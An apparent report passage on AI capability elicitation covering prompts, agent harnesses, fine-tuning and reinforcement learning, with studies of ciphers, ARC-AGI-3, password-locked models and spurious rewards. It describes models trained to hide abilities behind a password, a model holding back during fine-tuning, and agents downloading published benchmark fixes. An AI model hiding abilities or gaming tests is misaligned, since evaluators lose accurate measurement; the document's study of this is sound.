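Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. Explanations of ciphers tend to use 1 because it is the simplest and 3 because Julius Caesar used it, while people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4's accuracy does not match these frequencies perfectly. It did best on shifts of 1 and 3, although 13 was by far the most common in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix.

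Frequency also predicted scores on other tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32%. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order come up at similar rates, the scores were 82% and 80%. This makes it less likely that reversing an order is simply harder. Still, McCoy and colleagues found a correlation between frequency and accuracy, and did not retrain a model with different frequencies.

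The answer itself mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text. The second factor would make no difference if a model had learned the cipher perfectly, because only one answer would fit. When a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers seem possible, and it tends to produce the more likely text. GPT-4's errors follow this pattern. When the hidden message contained the odd phrase "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned,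 it sometimes produced famous quotations that had nothing to do with the message.

Wording had effects that are harder to explain. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt described the task as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But it also did better when the prompt began by saying that it must return an answer based on an input, which added no information about the task.

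McCoy and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts, and they claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models cannot do them. Prabhakar and colleagues tested how much better prompts could help. They gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words to decode at all 25 shifts. With a plain prompt, it scored zero on most shifts. When the prompt showed how to decode one letter at a time, its average rose to 32%. When they replaced the letters with numbers, so that the model did the same shifting as arithmetic, it scored almost perfectly.

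A tester who saw only the first result would have concluded that GPT-4 cannot apply a shift. The number version shows that it could do the underlying operation, but not whether any prompt would have raised accuracy on the letter version to the same level. Even with step-by-step prompts, training still affected accuracy on the letter version. It rose from 26% for the least likely answers to 70% for the most likely, and spiked at a shift of 13, even though 13 requires the most counting of any shift if a model can count in both directions. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that chain of thought combines memorisation with a real but error-prone form of reasoning.

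Knowing how a model was trained can help testers decide where to look for weaknesses. An ordinary cipher benchmark would encode natural sentences, so it would contain few unlikely answers and miss the weakness. McCoy and colleagues found it by asking what next-word prediction would favour, without inspecting the model's weights or first collecting its mistakes. They compare this to studying the factory that made a closed box. The method requires only general knowledge of the training.

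### When developers train the steps in

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. Users saw only the answer and the number of tokens in the hidden reasoning. This training added a second objective to next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* to see how much the results had changed.

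Task frequency mattered much less. On the original versions of five tasks, o1 scored about as well on rare variants as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 again sorted better into alphabetical than into reverse alphabetical order, and it decoded less likely messages better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Answer likelihood still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers.

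These results come from one early model with default settings, and later models may well do better on the same tasks. But they fit the idea that each stage of training leaves its own traces. There is also a theoretical reason to expect continuity. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) analyses chains of thought by the number of steps, the number of decisions at each step and the chance of error, and argues that the analysis still holds after reinforcement learning if the model writes out a chain of thought when it answers.

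The effect of asking for the steps has changed more. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K. Mathstral is tuned for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best result among the variants tested for prompts with worked examples.

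| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Worked examples by the model itself | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Llama still gained 14 points from the old sentence, while the other two gained about 2. Worked examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points compared with the bare question. Qwen lost only 1 point under the most favourable way of extracting the answer, although Pushkin and colleagues report a loss of about 5 in their summary.

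They attribute the losses to distraction, because the examples make a model that already writes its own solutions imitate someone else's style as well. The last row supports this for Mathstral, which scored slightly higher with examples it had written itself than with the question alone. The study covers only small models and school maths, and the models' extra training was not necessarily reinforcement learning. But it shows that a standard test can understate what a model can do. Mathstral's developer had announced a score of 77.1% using worked examples, which is lower than the score Pushkin and colleagues got by asking the question alone.

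*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that worked examples no longer improve the mathematical reasoning of strong models, and now mainly make the output follow the expected format. It suggests that strong models tend to ignore the examples. This is hard to reconcile with Mathstral's loss of 10 points, so the two studies disagree on why the benefit has disappeared.

OpenAI changed its prompting advice when it changed how it trained its models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI recommended simple, direct prompts for o1, without requests for a chain of thought, because the model already reasons internally. It also reported OpenAI's warning that solved examples could make results worse. The Decoder reported similar guidance for the whole o-series, including a warning against the phrase "think step by step". OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* treats reasoning models and GPT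 models as two families that need different prompts.

Prompting advice has kept changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to get there. It warns that old prompts often prescribe the process in too much detail, which can narrow the model's search. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, the guide also brought back giving the model a role, which people had dismissed as outdated. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directs developers to a separate prompting guide for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

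### Does wording matter less now?

This history could be good news for testers. OpenAI recommends simple prompts for o1 partly because the model understands instructions well. If models keep getting better at working out what people want, a tester who asks a clear question should get close to a model's best performance without knowing how its developer trained it. GSM8K results seem to support this, since adding one sentence to the prompt raised scores by 30 points in 2022 but by 2 points for Mathstral.

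Part of this fall comes from higher starting scores, since a model that already answers 84% of questions correctly cannot gain 30 points. A fairer comparison is the share of errors that the sentence removes, which was about 34% for Kojima and colleagues' model, 43% for Llama, 20% for Qwen and 14% for Mathstral. By this measure, the benefit still shrinks in models with more training in reasoning, but by less than the gain in points does.

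A plain question also works well because developers trained the models to write out reasoning on problems like these, so testers no longer need prompts to elicit it. This helps testers, but it resulted from the developers' knowledge of training. The evidence that wording matters less comes mostly from mathematics, which is among the things developers train most heavily, so it is weak evidence about tasks far from that training. o1 still did worse on rare versions of tasks once they became hard, and tests for dangerous capabilities may well include such unusual tasks.

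Testers still need to choose the conditions of a test. A tester who followed the 2022 habit of adding worked examples would have understated Mathstral's ability by 10 points. OpenAI recommends the highest level of reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 in tests meant to find the model's limits. A tester who uses a lower level may miss abilities even if the prompt is well worded.

Better instruction-following helps least when the expected format is rigid and the prompt does not explain it. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen one worked example and scored its answers with a program that looked for the final number in the dataset's notation. Qwen scored 3.0%, but it scored 86.9% when they instead asked it to restate its final answer as a single number.

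## Why harnesses work best when they match the model's training

When a tester runs a model as an agent, the harness reads the model's output at every step, so a formatting problem like the one that cut Qwen's score to 3.0% can recur many times in one task. The harness also writes nearly everything the model reads. Choosing a harness therefore involves many more decisions than wording a prompt, and how well some of them work may depend on how the developer trained the model.

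### What a harness controls

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness by three things it controls: what the model sees, how its actions run, and when the run ends. The harness keeps a record of the task so far, including the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. It then repeats three steps:

1. It builds the model's next input from the record, choosing which instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history to include.
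2. It takes the model's response, runs any action in it, collects the result and updates the record.
3. It checks whether to stop, for example because the budget has run out.

A language model produces only text, so the harness needs a rule for what counts as an action. *Benchmarking agent* describes a harness published by ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. The harness accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a reply in JSON, a standard data format, with exactly one action. A JSON reply with two actions breaks the rule even if both are good moves.

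Products differ widely in these choices. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted the tokens of fixed instructions and tool definitions that three programming harnesses send at every step. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, sends 16,600 tokens, and the open-source OpenCode sends 7,000. mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and gives the model one tool, a command line.

### How a mismatch causes failures

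Developers now train many models on agent tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how planning, tool use and error recovery are moving from the harness into the model's weights. This training has to happen in some harness, so the model practises with particular tool names, file-editing methods and ways of handling its history. The habits that training rewarded can then produce actions that a different harness rejects.

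Wang and colleagues produced a failure of this type with a small harness whose parts they could switch on and off. In one version, the harness listed every tool, and the model called each by name. In another, the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. In 95 of 96 runs of the search version on clinical calculation tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools it needed but then called them by name, and the harness rejected the calls. The model scored the same in both versions but used three times as many tokens when it had to search. When Wang and colleagues turned off a similar search feature in Hermes, a public harness, the model's success rate on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%.

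Other mismatches end the run. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a harness called OpenHands. Kimi often called the file-editing tool without the text it wanted to insert. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them Kimi's, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one of these runs, Kimi finished designing its solution, sent the same faulty edit four times and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. One of these, openJiuwen, has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi avoided the error there. METR's guidelines would probably class this failure as spurious, since a small change to the harness removes it.

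A mismatch can also leave no visible error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran an earlier model, Kimi K2.7, on ClawMark, a test of office-style work that spans several simulated days. With a harness called Pi CLI, more than 99% of runs ended normally, yet the average score was 11.9 out of 100, compared with 70.4 with OpenCode. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take, but the response contained no action or visible text. This fault explains little of the gap, because runs with it scored less than 1.3 points below runs without it.

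The form of the failures suggests that they come from habits learned in training, but none of these teams examined how the developers trained the models. The inference is most convincing for Qwen, whose call would have been correct in an ordinary harness.

### Training with a harness in the loop

Better evidence comes from researchers who did the training themselves. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on records of work done in one harness. Those models lost up to 29 points when the researchers moved them to another harness, while models without this fine-tuning varied far less.

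Li and colleagues cite a related result from Polar, a system by Xu and colleagues that runs reinforcement learning through an unmodified harness. Polar relays requests and responses between the harness and the model, and reconstructs the exact tokens needed for training. When Xu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model in different harnesses, it gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which was made for Qwen models, and 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex.

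The model may have gained little in Qwen Code because Qwen's developers had already adapted it to that harness, whereas it still had to learn the conventions of Codex. But the gains alone do not establish this. A model can also gain little because it starts near the best score it can reach, and it can gain a lot just by learning to work around a fault in the harness. Even so, an evaluator who ran the model in Codex before it was trained there would have measured a score 22.6 points lower than the one it reached afterward.

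Developers may be able to train models that depend less on one harness. According to Li and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that training designed with the harness in mind improved agents on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when the tools changed. *When Agents Fail* recommends training on the same tasks in several harnesses. If developers did this, outside evaluators would need to know less about which harness they had trained in.

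### Three explanations for a higher score

Models sometimes score much higher in a harness from the company that made them. Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models in three harnesses, collected several examples from public leaderboards and company reports. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness used for all models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so the gain from changing the harness was about twice the gap between the best and worst of them. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of tasks, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in the SWE-agent harness and between 72% and 75% in xAI's own.

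The maker's harness might match the model's training. It might also simply be a better harness that would raise any model's score, or it might let the model use more computation, for example by allowing more steps or retrying failures. Testing one model in two harnesses cannot separate these explanations. Testing several models in each harness helps, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for analysing the results:

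score = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>h</sub> + γ<sub>mh</sub> + ε

μ is the average of all the scores, α<sub>m</sub> is how far model *m*'s average across harnesses is above or below μ, and β<sub>h</sub> is the same for harness *h* across models. The interaction, γ<sub>mh</sub>, is the rest of that pair's average score, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. A harness that is better for every model has a high β, and a good match between a particular model and harness gives a high γ.

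Li and colleagues published scores that can illustrate this. They tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' harnesses. The table shows the percentage of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each of these two models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
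| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 |

The four scores from OpenHands and PI average 49.2%. Claude's average is 5.6 points below this, and the OpenHands average is 4.0 points above it. If these effects added up, Claude would score 47.6% in OpenHands (49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0). It scored 57.1%, so the interaction between model and harness is 9.5 points, more than twice the 4.0-point effect of the harness itself.

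Even an interaction this large need not come from training in a particular harness. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be why it does well there. It could have learned this habit in any harness.

If a match to training were the main cause, we would expect makers' harnesses to win fairly consistently. Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of the three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The test is also imperfect because companies do not necessarily train a model in the harness they sell with it.

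### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case in which a developer connected a harness to its model's training is a dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark ARC Prize introduced in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An AI system plays simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games.

The dispute began with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. In July, OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning from step to step and summarised old history instead of cutting it, a method called compaction.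 OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both settings, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. It now describes two test conditions. In the ARC Prize Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's provider, such as preserving reasoning from earlier steps.

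When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of about $19,000. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported the two scores side by side, but many others compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made this mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

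More computation does not explain Astra's gain of 37 points. TNW reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard one. ARC Prize observed that Astra recorded the rules of a game in a compact shorthand it had devised. If the private reasoning contains part of this working, a model that loses that reasoning has to reconstruct the rules repeatedly, which would explain both the lower score and the higher token use in the Standard harness.

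The result fits OpenAI's explanation that its models do best under the conditions they trained in. But ARC Prize's comparison changed how both reasoning and history were handled, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Keeping earlier reasoning and summarising a long history might also help a model that had never trained that way. Someone could test this by giving both features to models that had trained with them and models that had not, then checking whether the first group gains more.

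A result with a different model suggests that a good harness can account for much of a model's performance. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's general-purpose harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's official test. The harness gave the model ordinary tools such as a command line and file operations. Because Strands makes the harness, its claim carries less weight than a score that ARC Prize has verified. The result also doesn't rule out that the harness helped because it matched the model's training, since a model trained on programming tasks would be most familiar with a command line and files.

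The Standard harness left an elicitation gap of at least 37 points for Astra. Closing it required no secret knowledge of the training, because the provider offers the two features to its customers. It still required the provider's cooperation, because the reasoning is opaque to customers and an outside evaluator can use the provider's feature but cannot build a replacement for it.

### Studies that find small or inconsistent effects

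An agent's score varies between runs even when nothing changes, so Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a simple rerun, while changing the model changed 26%. On the 445 other scorable tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses on the same model were within 5 points, at 90% confidence. A single run could still be misleading. With one DeepSeek model, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant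 3.4 points in the second.

Liu and Han found larger effects for particular model-harness pairs, but in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 of its runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set.

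They also found little advantage in running a model in its maker's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's harness than in the other three. When Liu and Han removed the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, or used a year-old version, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score. If this model depended heavily on familiar tools, at least one of these changes should have lowered its score noticeably.

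These results come mostly from code repair, which developers train models on heavily, and from harnesses already refined for it. They suggest that a strong model doing familiar work can adapt to any competent harness. They do not conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 result, where one harness discarded information that the developer had trained the model to use.

Two other comparisons found that models matter more than harnesses. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues that Liu and Han describe, scores differed by 4.9 points from best to worst across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of these figures are from single runs, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more items are compared, so twelve models would probably differ more than five harnesses anyway. Wang and colleagues made a more balanced comparison,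 running five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times for each combination. On average, models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, harnesses for 12%, interactions between the two for another 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, harnesses and interactions together accounted for 40%.

### Harness faults that would hurt any model

Some of the largest reported harness effects have no clear connection to training. Liu and Han cite Zheng and colleagues, who tested the same model in five harnesses on programming tasks. One harness scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. The model and the main harness were the same, so the 54-point difference came from the connecting code.

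*When Agents Fail* reports that four models from four companies other than OpenAI scored highest in OpenAI's Codex harness on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long histories. Each scored 15 to 63 points higher in Codex than in its next-best harness. Codex seems well suited to that kind of task whatever the model. On SWE-bench tasks, however, one of the four, MiniMax M3, scored 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode, so a harness that is good for one kind of work may be poor for another.

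Li and colleagues show how a harness's default time limit can decide whether a model completes a task. They asked Kimi K3 to move some text in an image, and in two harnesses the model wrote a command that left the image editor waiting for input forever. PI has no default time limit, so the run received no further output and ended at its 40-minute deadline with no file. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that it had failed to close the editor, found that the command had already written the image, and completed the task in 11 minutes. Kimi was partly lucky, but its failure in PI was poor evidence that it cannot recover from errors.

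Small models seem to depend most on the harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on a laptop. It checks the files on disk and rejects the model's claim to have finished if the checks fail. A Gemma model with about 2 billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in this harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. Turning off most of the completion checks lowered scores by 0.152 on a separate set of tasks, and putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so other tests may show smaller gains.

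Differences in computation seem to explain less of the performance gap between harnesses than one might expect. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower. Liu and Han found that one GLM model cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain. Extra attempts can help if the harness can identify which one succeeded. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 with OpenCode solved 62.8% of the SWE-bench tasks in an average run, but 82.2% at least once in four runs.

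Many harness effects concern whether the model gives an answer at all. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model answered in each harness, and how well it scored on the questions it answered in every harness. In nine of ten combinations of model and task type, the harnesses differed more in the share of questions answered than in these scores. In eight of the ten, the scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while the share answered differed by as much as 0.54. A tester can find missing answers by reading the transcripts, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

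## Fine-tuning as a way to reveal ability

A tester who cannot find the right prompt or harness can fine-tune the model instead, adjusting its weights until it does the task under the tester's own conditions. If this works reliably, the tester does not need to know which tool names or question formats the developer used in training, because the model adapts to the tester's. This makes fine-tuning the strongest candidate for an elicitation method that works on any trainable system, including those that did not learn from text.

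The argument relies on gradient descent, the procedure used in almost all neural network training. The tester scores the system's output with a formula and calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. The tester then moves every weight slightly in the better direction and repeats. These steps don't depend on language, so they apply equally to a chatbot, a Go program and a model that predicts where a ball will land. They require only a measure of success and access to the weights, though outside evaluators often lack that access.

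Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a definition that is just as general. They call it reachability. For a system with weights θ, a performance measure *J* and a training budget *B*,

Reach<sub>B</sub>(θ) = the highest average *J* that any allowed training procedure achieves from θ within budget *B*

The average is over the random choices made in training. Subtracting the current performance *J*(θ) gives an elicitation gap whose definition includes the budget and the allowed methods. The average result of any single procedure is a lower bound on what the system could reach.

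### What the tester has to supply

Supervised fine-tuning, one way to reveal ability, requires demonstrations as well as weights and a score. Demonstrations are inputs paired with good outputs, and gradient descent makes those outputs more likely. They must use the system's input and output formats, so the tester has to know what those are. A Go program, for example, receives board positions and returns moves, so it can't be trained on a written explanation of an opening. These formats are the part of the training regime that a developer can least easily hide, because anyone who runs the system has to use them.

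Reinforcement learning needs a reward but no demonstrations. Writing the reward takes knowledge of the task more than of the system's training, though it is harder than it sounds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that supply rewards to language models. In one audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one but written differently.

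Random mistakes in the reward mostly slow learning down, while undeserved rewards that a model can learn to trigger do much more harm. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, used a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. A tester who trusted the faulty reward would have blamed the model for a failure that the fine-tuning caused.

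Reinforcement learning also needs early successes, because it can only make more common what the system already does occasionally. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, shows why. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer with the others:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

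Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers eight times, and the only right answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

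If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains at least one success, and so is useful, with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. About 7.7% of groups are useful at a success rate of 1%, and only 0.8% at a rate of 0.1%. At a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about a million answers, on average, to get one useful group.

Knowing how the model was trained helps again here, because a tester who knows which prompt or harness suits the model might raise its starting success rate from 0.1% to 1%. Groups of attempts that are useful for training would then be almost ten times as common. A tester who doesn't know how to get a first success may train for a long time without improvement and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

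### Models built to hide an ability

Researchers can measure how well fine-tuning recovers an ability only if they know the model already has it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. METR later suggested using these models to check an elicitation procedure.

Greenblatt and colleagues took language models of about 7 billion weights and trained each to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They hid four abilities this way: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then tried to recover the strong performance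 without the password. Because they could enter the password to measure the best score, they knew the true size of the elicitation gap, which testers of ordinary models never know.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks where the model writes a long answer. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and easy to memorise. Results were similar whether the trigger was a password or a change of setting. In one variation, a model solved maths problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation, and fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions recovered its ability just as easily.

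When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations from one area of maths, its hidden performance also returned in the other areas. A model that hid its ability in both coding and maths recovered both after demonstrations of only one. Training on one subject often restored the other even when each had its own password, although those locks were less secure to begin with.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues also used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, no matter how many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

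Even correct demonstrations can fail to bring out a model's full ability. When the locked model was trained on reference explanations of mistakes in code, it never performed as well as it did with the password. Training it on explanations by the strong model it had learned to imitate closed most of the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model could not reproduce the reference explanations well. A tester would not normally have examples in exactly the style a system can easily produce, but knowing how the system was trained would help in writing them.

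For cases without good demonstrations, they tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. The simplest, expert iteration, repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts 640 problems.
2. A checker picks out the 64 best answers, which are the correct ones if there are enough.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on those answers.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in maths, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens instead, there was nothing useful to reinforce. First fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of middling quality often made reinforcement learning much faster. Greenblatt and colleagues also could not easily get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work, and they note that more complex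 behaviour may require the expertise of a major developer.

The experiments therefore support the claim that fine-tuning is neutral between paradigms, but mainly when good demonstrations exist. In that case, nobody needed to know the password or how the system had been locked. Without good demonstrations, success depended on how the system already behaved. This limits tests of very capable systems, because people may be unable to demonstrate an ability that exceeds their own.

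Password locks may also be easier to undo than natural gaps. Locking trained each model to give strong answers whenever it saw the password, so good answers were probably closer to the surface than in an ordinary model. In some settings, even training on the weak model's poor answers raised the score slightly, which suggests the lock is fragile. To check this, the researchers trained a tiny model of 18 million weights from scratch with the lock built in. It needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as one locked afterwards, but the total was still small. They conclude that their results are more informative about models that hide an ability on purpose than about abilities that testers miss by accident. A model that could recognise the fine-tuning might also hold back during it, and these simple locks do not imitate that.

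### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) shows how much reinforcement learning can change a model's score without teaching it anything. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with GRPO and five different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
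|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the information behind the improvement must already have been in the model or its inputs. Shao and colleagues took this as support for the view that reinforcement learning, at the scale open-source developers use, mostly triggers abilities learned in pretraining. But random rewards rarely helped Llama models or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

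The proposed explanation is a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one. If the limit is 20%, a reward stops pushing the token's probability up once *r* exceeds 1.2, and a penalty stops pushing it down once *r* falls below 0.8. With coin-toss rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average while *r* is between these limits. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so *r* tends to move back towards the range between the limits.

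This downward correction fails for tokens that the model already strongly prefers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper limit. Since no probability can exceed 1, the correction never happens, and random rewards make the token still more likely. On this account, training on noise strengthens whatever habits the model learned in pretraining.

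For Qwen2.5-Math, one of those habits was to reason in Python code, which the model wrote but could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, but this can explain only part of the improvement. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points to 60.9%, and random rewards raised it by about twice as much.

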